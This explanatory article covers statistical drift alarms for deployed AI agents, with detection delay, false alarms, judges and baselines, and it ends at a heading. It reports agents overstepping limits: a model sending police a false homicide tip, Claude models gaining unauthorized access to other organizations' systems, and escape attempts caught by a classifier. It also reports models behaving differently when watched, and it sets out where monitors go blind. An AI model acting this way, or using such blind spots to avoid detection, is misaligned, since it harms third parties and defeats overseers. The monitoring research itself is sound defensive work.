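# Behavioral drift alarms for deployed AI agents: detection delay, false alarms and human response

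## What a drift alarm is and how it is judged

A drift alarm detects when an AI agent no longer behaves as it used to. It compares ongoing measurements of the agent's work with a record of normal behavior, and alerts a person when the difference is larger than chance would easily explain. Manufacturers have long used the same statistical methods to detect when a machine has slipped out of adjustment, and network operators use them to look for intruders, but their use on AI agents is recent.

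Here, an agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes such systems as making decisions and acting for their users, with tools that include coding environments and email clients. A user may ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email.

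People can be slow to find out what a deployed agent has done. On the night of July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but left it free to submit forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic acknowledged, in remarks included in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), that the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

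Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The department says the company told the police on October 7; a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as October 8 and explains that a technical review came first. The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the message in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms among four categories of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until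 it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts compared with a reference period. The tip was a single action, so it was not drift. A model filled in one form, under instructions that had left the gap open from the start, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would have acted differently a month earlier. An alarm that tracks the rate of such actions would hardly have moved, which is the correct result. The case is relevant to drift because of the 72 days. A false tip does its harm once, but an agent that has drifted keeps producing bad work until somebody stops it, so the damage grows each day that nobody knows.

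### What makes an agent drift

An agent's behavior depends on more than its underlying model. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists changes in prompts, user populations and document collections, along with model updates and hostile use, as reasons a system that was sound at release may not stay sound. For agents, it is convenient to sort the causes by which part has changed.

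An agent's behavior can drift when its provider replaces or retrains the model, so that the same request starts to get different treatment. An operator who rewords the instructions to make the agent faster may find that it has stopped asking for confirmation. Tools can also change, as when a database begins to return records that it used to withhold, or a website moves a button and the agent starts looking for a workaround. An agent that stores notes between tasks can write down a shortcut once and follow it from then on, even though no human has altered anything. The incoming work can change too, because customers ask for different things or because some of them have learned which wording gets the agent to overstep.

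Some of these changes are dated in the operator's records. Others show up only in the agent's behavior, and an alarm is most useful for these. The alarm does not identify the cause, however. The flagged share of tasks might rise because requests have become harder, even if the agent treats any given request exactly as before, and the person who answers the alarm has to work out whether this has happened. According to Xie, the older literature on "concept drift" in machine learning mostly concerned changes in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels, but in a deployed language model the tools, user feedback or refusal policy may shift too. Xie regards such shifts as changes of regime, which call for different methods from those that catch isolated errors.

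One way to catch isolated errors is to check each action separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a check can prevent harm altogether if the action looks wrong on its own. It would have been the right method for the police tip. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked all the cases it disclosed. The test was lenient because the builders knew the cases, but the result suggests that software can recognize actions like these one at a time.

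Drift can occur without any such action. Suppose an agent that issues refunds becomes slightly more generous. Every refund might be defensible, and a check that examines them one at a time might pass them all, even as the share that goes beyond the shop's rules triples. Only a comparison across many tasks would reveal this. A drift alarm therefore needs a number of completed tasks before it has anything to compare, and it cannot prevent the first bad ones.

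### One alarm from score to action

To follow an alarm from beginning to end, suppose the refund agent handles about 250 requests a day. After each request a judge, which is a language model that scores an agent's work, reads the record of the task and records a 1 if the agent exceeded its instructions and a 0 if it did not. These numbers, in order, form the score stream. Xie argues that this reduction makes the problem tractable because it turns prompts, tool outputs and user reactions into a single sequence Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, …, to which established statistical methods apply. No single score suits every purpose. For example, a stream that records excessive refunds will not show that the agent has become rude.

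The shop next needs a baseline, a record of normal behavior to compare new scores with. In the past month, the judge flagged about five of every 500 tasks. The detector is the rule that turns the stream of scores into a decision. The shop uses a crude one that counts the flagged tasks among the latest 500. The alarm goes off when this count reaches the threshold, which the shop has set at 15.

Xie gives the general form. The alarm time τ is the first moment t at which a detection statistic W, computed from the scores up to that moment, passes a limit b:

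τ = the first t for which W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b

In the simplest model, the scores follow one distribution, F₀, until an unknown time κ, and another, F₁, afterwards. The detector's operator does not know κ or whether it has passed, and chooses b to limit false alarms while F₀ holds. Xie adds that for language models, the more realistic version lets each score depend on what came before. The article is a statistician's argument for this framework and contains no experiments, so it supports the design of the chain but does not show how well such a chain performs on real agents.

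Now suppose that on Monday morning somebody edits the shop's refund policy, and the agent takes a new sentence as permission to exceed its limit. The flagged share rises to about three in 100. The count climbs gradually, because most of the latest 500 tasks still date from the previous week and new tasks take time to displace them. On Wednesday it reaches 15, and the alarm goes to the engineer on duty. The engineer opens the flagged tasks on Thursday morning, finds the same sentence in nearly all of them and restores the old text. Xie mentions other options, including recalibrating or auditing the system, sending its work to human reviewers, suspending a single feature or falling back on another system.

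The excessive refunds stopped on Thursday, when the engineer acted. The alarm on Wednesday had stopped nothing.

### The measures

The detection delay is the time, or the number of tasks, between the start of drift and the alarm. In the shop it ran from Monday to Wednesday, or about 500 tasks. Counting in tasks is often more informative, because evidence and harm both build up task by task, and a busy agent completes more tasks in the same time. Outside a simulation, people can measure the delay only after they have worked out when the drift began.

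A false alarm is one that goes off when nothing has changed. Even a steady agent will occasionally exceed its instructions several times in quick succession, and if the cluster is large enough the count reaches the threshold. The usual measure of how often this happens is the average run length (ARL), which is the average time, or number of tasks, before a steady agent sets off an alarm. A longer ARL means fewer false alarms. A single agent whose detector has an ARL of 100 days and restarts after each alarm will average between three and four false alarms a year. Because the ARL is an average, the first may come in the first week.

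Raising the alarm threshold increases both the ARL and the detection delay. If the shop had raised its threshold to 20, chance clusters would have reached it less often, but the alarm about the policy edit would probably have come later. With a well-designed detector, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the ARL, so a large increase in ARL adds relatively little delay.

A nonactionable alarm is one that calls for no action, whether it is false or true but unimportant. During a holiday sale, for example, customers may ask for more exceptions, and the flagged share may rise for weeks in a way that the manager foresaw and accepts. An alarm about this rise reports a real change, but the engineer who answers it has nothing to do. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that are real, and the holiday alarm counts as real. A system can therefore have high precision even when most of its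 alarms are nonactionable.

Response time is the time between an alarm and a person's first action on it, and it depends on the person as well as the software. Detection delay and response time add up to how long drift runs before anyone begins to deal with it. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms. If the extra alarms make people slower to respond, a pattern known as alarm fatigue, the increase in response time may cancel out the reduction in detection delay.

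### Why most alarms can be false when the detector is good

Precision depends heavily on how common drift is. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 checks, each of one agent on one day, and drift is under way in 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of drift cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks will find nine of the 10. It will also raise about 100 false alarms in the remaining 9,990 checks, so only nine of its roughly 109 alarms, or 8%, will be real.

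In general, if p is the share of checks in which drift is present, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate in the rest, then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the false alarms dominate the denominator. Changing one number at a time shows where an improvement would help:

| Checks with drift, of 10,000 | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
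|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely improve precision. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise precision close to one half, about the same as if drift were ten times as common. The count is simplified because it treats every check as a separate event, while a real detector carries evidence over from one day to the next.

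Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the same effect on a far larger scale, though for single incidents and not for drift. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did. That search missed a set of transcripts, discovered in August, that contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

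Anthropic deliberately favored breadth over precision in the first stage, which looked for traces such as web addresses, most of which are innocent. The narrow search still missed a case, and the wide one returned more results than any human team could have read.

In a hypothetical example of these trade-offs, a company runs a fleet of 200 agents, each of which carries out 1,000 tasks a day. A checker flags every task in which the agent exceeded its instructions, normally 1% of tasks. A large drift raises that share to 3%, and a subtle one to 1.2%. The whole fleet has six real drifts a year.

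## What to measure in an agent and what to compare it with

The checker in that fleet never makes a mistake, but real scores do. Each kind of score responds to some changes in behavior and misses others, so the choice of score determines which drifts the alarm can find, whatever detector is used.

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, people who oversee an AI system can watch four things: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works), the reasoning text it writes, its actions on the outside world, and the messages it exchanges with other agents. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concludes that current oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that further development may remove.

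### Steps and tool calls

The easiest scores to collect come from the record of each step an agent takes: which tool it called, how long the call took, whether it returned an error and how much text came back. Software can collect all this without using another model as a judge.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested how much such records reveal, using 2,823 agent runs. The agents ran on three small open models and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each step, a program turned the record into at least 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarized the wording of the output, four measured how uncertain the model had been about its words, and the rest described the action. The main monitor learned from healthy runs alone to predict the next step's numbers from the earlier ones. For each number it then calculated

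surprise = ((predicted value − observed value) / typical error)²

and kept the largest result. A running sum, of the kind that the next section explains, added up the surprise from step to step, separately for wording, uncertainty and actions. The alarm went off when any of these sums passed a threshold that only about 5% of healthy runs had reached.

This monitor is meant to detect a single run that goes wrong partway, which is a briefer event than behavioral drift. The results still matter for drift because an operator can record whether the monitor went off in each run and use those records as a score stream.

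Dubey introduced failures of known types into the runs and counted how many the monitor detected. The ranges show how much that count varied between data sets.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats the same steps | 48–100% |
| Tool cascade | Tool errors pile up from call to call | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | The agent turns to a different goal | 66–86% in four of five data sets |
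| Malformed data | A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | A search returns an off-topic document | 0–20% |

The monitor did well when a failure changed what the agent did, and badly when it changed only the content the agent was working with. The same difference appeared on a benchmark that other researchers had built, where the monitor detected 51% of cases in which an agent took actions beyond its privileges and 4% of cases in which an agent gave inaccurate information. Dubey then added nine measurements of content, such as whether a search result shared any vocabulary with the query. These raised detection of content failures from 28% to 59% without reducing detection of the other failures. The monitor still misses numbers that are wrong but plausible. If a tool reports an order total of $84 when the customer paid $48, every measurement of the step looks normal.

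The monitor also missed gradual changes of goal, though it caught most abrupt ones. Each step in a gradual change is easy to predict from the one before, so the surprise stays low.

Almost all these failures were artificial, which is a further reason for caution. Dubey also collected 30 runs without any interference, and 11 of them failed on their own. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it added material that its sources did not support. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts, and it ranked the 11 failures no higher than healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the final step was empty caught all seven silent stops. Eleven failures are too few to establish a detection rate, and Dubey had set the model to produce more random output than usual, which disrupted the monitor's baseline for normal behavior. But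 operators still have no evidence that the percentages in the table will hold in service.

### Judges

An AI judge can score things that no simple measurement captures, such as whether an explanation to a customer was honest. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text.

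Dubey also tested a judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labeled cases. It caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the healthy cases. An earlier simulation in the same work had assumed rates of 90% and 2%. Using the measured rates instead cut the benefit of running the judge when the monitor indicated a possible problem by about half.

The judge's errors were concentrated in particular kinds of failure. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases of context corruption, in which false or damaged content enters the material the agent is working from. This is probably because an agent that accepts bad input often reasons sensibly from it, so its work looks sound to the judge. The step monitor caught every case of context corruption in the same data set, though it was weak on related content failures elsewhere. A judge and a step monitor are therefore more useful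 to an operator together than their separate detection rates suggest.

For drift, the judge's false flags can do more damage than its misses. Suppose the agent really exceeds its instructions in a share b of tasks, the judge catches a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Then

flagged share = d·b + f·(1 − b)

With Dubey's measured rates, an agent that exceeds its instructions in 1% of tasks has a flagged share of 5.7%. If the real share triples to 3%, the flagged share rises to 6.7%, an increase of less than a fifth. Any detector will take longer to distinguish such a small increase from chance. With the rates the simulation assumed, the flagged share would rise from 2.9% to 4.6%, which is much easier to notice.

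Missed cases are less of a problem if their share stays the same from month to month, because the counts before and after the drift then shrink in the same proportion. A drift alarm can therefore use counts that are lower bounds. When AISI built a monitor to count attempts at cheating in its tests, researchers compared its results with cases that people had found by hand, estimated what it missed and treated its counts as lower bounds.

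### Checks with a definite answer

A program can answer some questions about an agent's work. The refund shop, for example, could compare every payment with the limit in its rules without a judge.

Dubey wrote three checks of this kind. The first uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate the total it reported. The second confirms that the agent made every call the task required, and the third tests whether each tool result has a form the tool can return. None needs a baseline or a threshold.

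Recalculating the totals caught 60% of the failures in one set of runs, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 96%, with no false positives in 63 healthy runs. The step monitor caught 54% of the same failures and gave false alarms in 11 of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in these runs, so for a fairer test Dubey froze the checks and collected another 120 runs. The checks caught 93% of the new failures, with no false positives in 64 healthy runs.

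Having no false positives in 64 healthy runs is weak evidence that a check's false-positive rate is low enough for this fleet. A check that wrongly flagged 4.6% of healthy runs would still have about one chance in 20 of flagging none of the 64. The fleet completes 200,000 tasks a day, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean about 200 false flags daily. The check on the form of tool results had no false positives in 1,825 healthy runs, which by the same reasoning puts its rate below about 0.16%. However, it detects fewer kinds of failure, catching 46% of context corruption, 44% of looping and none of the other failures that Dubey introduced.

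These checks give the best scores available, but only for a limited part of an agent's work. A program can check a total by recomputing it, but it can't check this way whether the agent has started giving customers misleading advice.

### Fixed test questions

All the scores described so far come from real work, which changes from week to week. An operator can control for this by asking the agent the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Any difference then cannot be due to harder requests from customers.

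Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, turn such answers into a number. A program converts each answer into a list of coordinates, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The agent answers each question several times and the program averages the results. The distance between the agent's behavior at times t and t′ is then

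D = (1/M) · ‖X(t) − X(t′)‖

where M is the number of questions and X(t) is the table of average answers at time t. A large D shows that the answers have changed, though a person still has to decide whether they have become worse.

Test questions don't measure how a model behaves in situations they don't cover, and they are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. According to AISI, advanced models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings of December 2026, says that models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

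*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical forum post, includes figures Anthropic has published on how often a suspicion of being tested influences its models. In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts received a score that links the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The scores come from readings of the model's internal activity, so they can include suspicions that it never wrote down. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

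Without that estimate, it is hard to say how much a fixed test loses. If a model always behaved a little better in tests, its scores could still be compared over time. Comparisons fail when test behavior and working behavior change separately. An agent might keep giving the same careful answers to test questions while its real work became careless, and the scores would not change. Or a new version of the model might be better at recognizing the test, and its answers would shift even though the agent treated customers exactly as before. Fixed questions are therefore a poor choice as the only score, but a useful second one to help find out whether the model itself has changed.

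### Readings from inside the model

A monitor can measure a model's internal activations instead of what it writes or does. One technique uses "persona vectors", directions in the model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. The further the activations lie along one of these directions, the more strongly the model is expressing that trait, so the trait can be measured as a number at every step.

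Dubey concedes that such readings are better than step records for anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The evidence Dubey cites includes probes, small programs trained to interpret activations, that predict a failure from the first round of a task, much earlier than outward behavior does. AISI, however, lists internal representations that humans can interpret among the properties that may be lost as AI develops further.

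Most companies that deploy agents cannot use these methods, because they rent a model through an interface and have no access to its weights. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a substitute that needs only text. It compares each user request with two sets of reference sentences, one describing good working habits and the other mistakes that users have complained about. The score is the request's average similarity to the three closest sentences about good habits minus its average similarity to the three closest sentences about mistakes.

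On held-out requests from real coding sessions, the score ranked a good request above a problematic one 83% of the time, with another language model supplying the correct labels. The product's own developer reported this result. As a drift measure, the score is limited because it reflects what the user asked, not what the agent did, so an agent could abandon all its good habits without changing the score. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the reference sentences. On a synthetic test set, the ranking was no better than chance (51%) when they were abstract maxims, and rewriting them as concrete first-person descriptions of tasks raised the figure to 79%.

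### When to replace the baseline

Behavior that is normal for one model may be abnormal for another. Dubey calibrated the step monitor on healthy runs of one small model, Qwen 2.5, then used it on another, Llama 3.1, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor gave false alarms in 75% of Llama's healthy runs.

Raising the threshold would not have helped, because the monitor's scores no longer separated failed runs from healthy ones. Its ranking score was 0.527. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance level. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised the ranking score to 0.885. The tasks had not become easier to monitor, so the old baseline was the problem. The checks with a definite answer needed no adjustment between Qwen and Llama, and they caught all 110 failures with no false positives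 in the 10 healthy runs.

When a provider replaces the model behind an agent, the first alarm may well be correct, because behavior has changed. But if nobody rebuilds the baseline, the alarm will keep going off on healthy work. Rebuilding requires collecting new healthy runs, which takes time, and the alarm is of little use until that is done. Whatever the new model does in those runs becomes the definition of normal, so somebody should review them before accepting them. Dubey found that a change in the randomness setting was enough to spoil a baseline, which means that many smaller configuration changes also require a new one.

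Changes of this kind at least have a date. Agents with a memory also change gradually, as they learn, and there is then no obvious moment to start again. Helm and colleagues compared two ways of dealing with this. Both use control limits, a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a score S leaves the range

μ − kσ to μ + kσ

where μ is the average of the scores in the baseline, σ is their standard deviation and k sets how far a score may stray. With fixed limits, the baseline is an early period that never changes. With moving limits it is always the most recent stretch, so the range shifts along with the agents' behavior.

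The test simulated five agents that answered questions from memory and learned by asking one another. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, and the other 10 had answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about the weather. Agents in the simulation had to change their answers to stay accurate on those 10 questions. Agents that kept the first answer they had learned fell to about 20% accuracy on them, while agents that updated their memories did considerably better.

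Fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, caused repeated false alarms because the score drifted out of range as the agents learned new information. When the limits were recalculated from the latest 200 steps, they moved with the score, which stayed mostly within them.

Moving limits have the opposite weakness, because they adjust to slow change even when it is unwelcome. If the refund agent's rate of excessive refunds rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, it goes from 1% to 2.2% in a year, but no month looks very different from the one before. Even a sudden change stands out only until it has lasted long enough to fill the whole baseline period. After that, the alarm is no more likely to go off than it was before the change. Helm and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the scores behave, that moving limits can fail to detect harmful change if it comes slowly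 enough.

They also conjecture, without proof, that no monitor can tolerate all legitimate learning and still detect every adversary. Their experiments used simple question-answering agents, and the proof they do give assumes that scores in normal operation are independent and follow one unchanging distribution, which they acknowledge was not true even in their simulation. However, the weakness of moving limits does not depend on these details, because it comes from updating the baseline with recent data.

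An operator can use moving limits to detect sudden changes and a less frequent comparison with a fixed reference period to measure how much the agent has changed in total. Since the fixed comparison will eventually flag legitimate learning, it works best as a scheduled review in which a person decides whether to accept the accumulated change and start a new reference period. In the refund example, a comparison with the previous January would show that the rate had more than doubled.

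### When the judge changes

A baseline can go out of date even if the agent stays the same, because the judge may change. Judges are usually rented models too, and a provider can update one without announcing it. If the agent's real rate of exceeding instructions stays at 1% but the judge's false-flag rate rises from 5.2% to 6.2%, the formula for the flagged share gives an increase from 5.7% to 6.7%. A tripling of bad behavior with the judge unchanged would produce the same increase. An engineer may therefore roll back a healthy agent or, having learned to blame the judge, ignore a real failure.

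Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a second alarm that watches the judge. It relies on a set of "anchors", which are old items with scores from human raters. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors. The average gap between its scores and the human scores becomes the baseline. The judge does not have to agree with people, as long as it disagrees consistently.
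2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new item.
3. Software records the gap as g = (y − h + 1)/2, where y is the judge's new score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1. Perfect agreement gives 0.5.
4. The second alarm goes off if the gaps depart from their baseline in either direction. It uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a later section explains.
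5. A guard window of W items then settles which cause to blame.

The anchors and their human scores never change, so nothing the agent does can affect the gaps. Only a change in the judge can. The reverse is not true, because a changed judge also distorts the scores of new work and can set off the main alarm. It may even do so before the second alarm has gathered enough evidence, and the guard window exists for this case. Writing τ_main and τ_anchor for the times of the two alarms, the rule is

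judge drift, if τ_anchor ≤ τ_main + W

system drift, if τ_anchor > τ_main + W

An alarm that never goes off counts as infinitely late, and if neither alarm goes off, there is no verdict. Once the main alarm has gone off, the team waits for up to W more items to see whether the judge is at fault. In the refund shop, a window of 300 items would delay a verdict against the agent by more than a day, but would not delay the alarm itself.

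Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 rated answers from AI assistants, with 60 streams for each condition and the change after item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. In the first test, a real change of the judge's model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, made the judge more lenient by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second alarm identified this as judge drift in all 60 streams. On a second data set, of summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 streams and raised no alarm in the other 10.

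None of these runs ended with the change attributed to the system, but this was partly guaranteed because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. A prompt telling the judge to be strict was a harder test because it lowered most scores, which could set off the main alarm and wrongly implicate the system. The system had also deteriorated in half of the 120 streams. Li's rule attributed the change to the judge in 91 of the 120 streams with a guard window of 50 items, and in 110 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further and the second alarm was faster, the rule made no errors with the 300-item window. Li reports this result as 240 out of 240, although the accompanying table lists 120 runs.

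Blaming the judge counts as correct in all these streams, even those in which the system had also become worse, because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy and the team should repair it before drawing any conclusion about the system. That is sensible, but a real deterioration can go unrecognized until the judge is repaired.

The method also depends on having enough anchors. In a test with a large artificial change in the judge, the rule did not wrongly attribute the change to the system in any of 60 streams when it used 200 anchors, rescored at a rate of one in every five items. With 50 anchors at one in every 20, the main alarm usually went off long before the second alarm could respond, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams. A subtle change takes longer to detect, even with the larger set. The lenient judge went undetected for a median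 of 498 items, by which time it had rescored about 100 anchors.

If the refund shop adopts a more generous policy, the human scores on the anchors become outdated, and people have to score the anchors again. Scoring would be more work for agents than it was in Li's tests, because a rater can assess an answer or a summary in a minute or two, whereas the record of an agent's task may contain dozens of tool calls. The second alarm also combines anchors on all topics, so it is less sensitive to a judge that has changed only in how it scores one topic, such as programming.

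### One stream or several

The main score stream has the same difficulty with changes that affect only one kind of work. Suppose that requests about damaged goods make up 5% of an agent's tasks, and that its rate of exceeding instructions on them jumps from 1% to 5%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 1.2%

This is the subtle drift in the fleet example. It is a fivefold increase for customers with damaged goods, but across all tasks it is a small shift that could take a long time to detect.

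Li measured how pooling evidence across topics affects detection. In one experiment, quality fell only in the helpfulness of answers to creative requests. An inexpensive judge scored every item but overrated the affected answers, and a stronger judge scored a sample. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the items. At the same sampling rate, a monitor that kept separate evidence for each combination of topic and scoring criterion detected the mild fall in about 73% of streams. Its detection rate dropped to half of streams at 20% sampling and almost none at 10%. When the fall was severe and the stronger judge scored 30% of the items, the pooled monitor detected it in 42% of streams and the separate one in 95%.

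Separate streams also help when the mix of work changes. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions on 3% of difficult requests and 0.5% of easy ones. If difficult requests go from a fifth of the total to two fifths, the pooled rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, although the agent treats both kinds as before. A pooled alarm may well go off. Separate streams would show that neither rate had changed, and the engineer could look for the cause in the incoming requests.

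Separate streams each have less data. At 250 requests a day, the shop would receive only 12 or 13 about damaged goods, and a detector that needs a hundred tasks to recognize a change would take more than a week. More streams also mean more chances of a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. With 30 combinations of topic and criterion, Li requires 30 times as much evidence from any one of them as a single stream would need at the same overall false-alarm probability. This lengthens the delay, but by less than thirtyfold, because the evidence multiplies from item to item once drift is under way. It therefore makes sense to separate the kinds of work in which a failure would be serious or the agent follows different rules, and to pool the rest.

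Separation cannot make up for a score that doesn't reflect the problem. Li repeated the experiment across the different combinations, and the detection rate ranged from zero to 100%. It was close to zero for answer verbosity on nearly every topic, where the inexpensive judge's scores bore little relation to the stronger judge's.

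## How a detector trades delay against false alarms

Even a steady agent's scores vary by chance. One agent in the example fleet carries out 1,000 tasks a day, of which 1% are normally flagged. It averages 10 flagged tasks a day, but may have six on one day and 15 on another. A detector has to distinguish this variation from a lasting change. Detecting a change sooner means risking more false alarms, and statisticians have worked out the exact limit of this tradeoff for simple cases.

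### Judging each measurement alone

Shewhart's control chart, one of the earliest tools of industrial quality control, compares each measurement with fixed limits, commonly set three standard deviations from the normal average. A single task's score of 0 or 1 gives too little information to plot, so suppose the operator charts the number of flagged tasks per day. With a normal average of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1, the upper limit is 19.4. The alarm therefore goes off on any day with 20 or more flagged tasks, which happens about once in 300 days when the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

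If the flagged share jumps to 3%, the daily count averages 30 and the chart has a 98% chance of catching the drift on the first full day. If the share rises only to 1.2%, the count averages 12 and reaches 20 on about one day in 49. The operator would wait seven weeks on average, during which the agent would exceed its instructions about 100 extra times. The combined counts from those weeks would leave little doubt that the share had risen, even if no single day's count stood out.

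In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this weakness "information loss", because the chart ignores all earlier observations. They also cite a result that, among detectors with the same rate of false alarms, the chart has the best chance of catching a change on the first measurement after it happens. It is therefore a good choice for sudden, large failures.

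### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a procedure now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), Shewhart and Page both wanted methods that were easy to use and worked well, and proofs that the methods were optimal came later.

CUSUM needs two descriptions of the scores: the normal distribution f₀ and the distribution f₁ that would hold after drift. For each task it calculates the log-likelihood ratio

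ℓ = ln( f₁(score) / f₀(score) )

which is positive if the score is more likely under drift and negative if it is more likely under normal behavior. For a drift from 1% to 3%, a flagged task is three times as likely after the drift as before, so it contributes ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10. An unflagged task is slightly less likely after the drift and contributes ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204. The running total is

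S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), starting from S₀ = 0

and the alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. A short stretch of tasks shows how the total moves:

| Tasks | Flagged? | Contribution | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | No | −0.02 each | 0 |
| 11 | Yes | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 12–41 | No | −0.61 in all | 0.49 |
| 42 | Yes | +1.10 | 1.58 |
| 43–52 | No | −0.20 in all | 1.38 |
| 53 | Yes | +1.10 | 2.48 |

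Each flagged task raises the total, and it takes 54 unflagged tasks to cancel that increase. At the normal rate, flagged tasks are 100 apart on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After a drift to 3%, they are only about 33 apart, so the total climbs.

Without the floor at zero, good behavior would lower the total and so delay the detection of later drift. In a normal month of 30,000 tasks, the plain sum would fall by about 277, and a drifted agent would then need some 21,000 tasks, or three weeks, to bring it back to where it started. The floor also helps the engineer find the cause. The last time the total was zero is an estimate of when the drift began, so in the table the engineer would look for an edited instruction or a new tool around task 10.

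A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through a case with ordinary measurements. The average of a simulated process rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh of 15 measurements. None of the eight later measurements falls outside the Shewhart limits, but CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth of them. The same chapter calculates how many measurements each method needs on average:

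| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

EWMA stands for exponentially weighted moving average, a running average in which older measurements count for less. With the settings used here, it performs almost exactly like CUSUM. Both detect small shifts about four times faster than the Shewhart chart and raise fewer false alarms, but they are slightly slower to detect very large shifts. According to the chapter, operators often run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart side by side for this reason.

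Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect of the threshold with a simulated shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too small to spot by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### What "best" means for a detector

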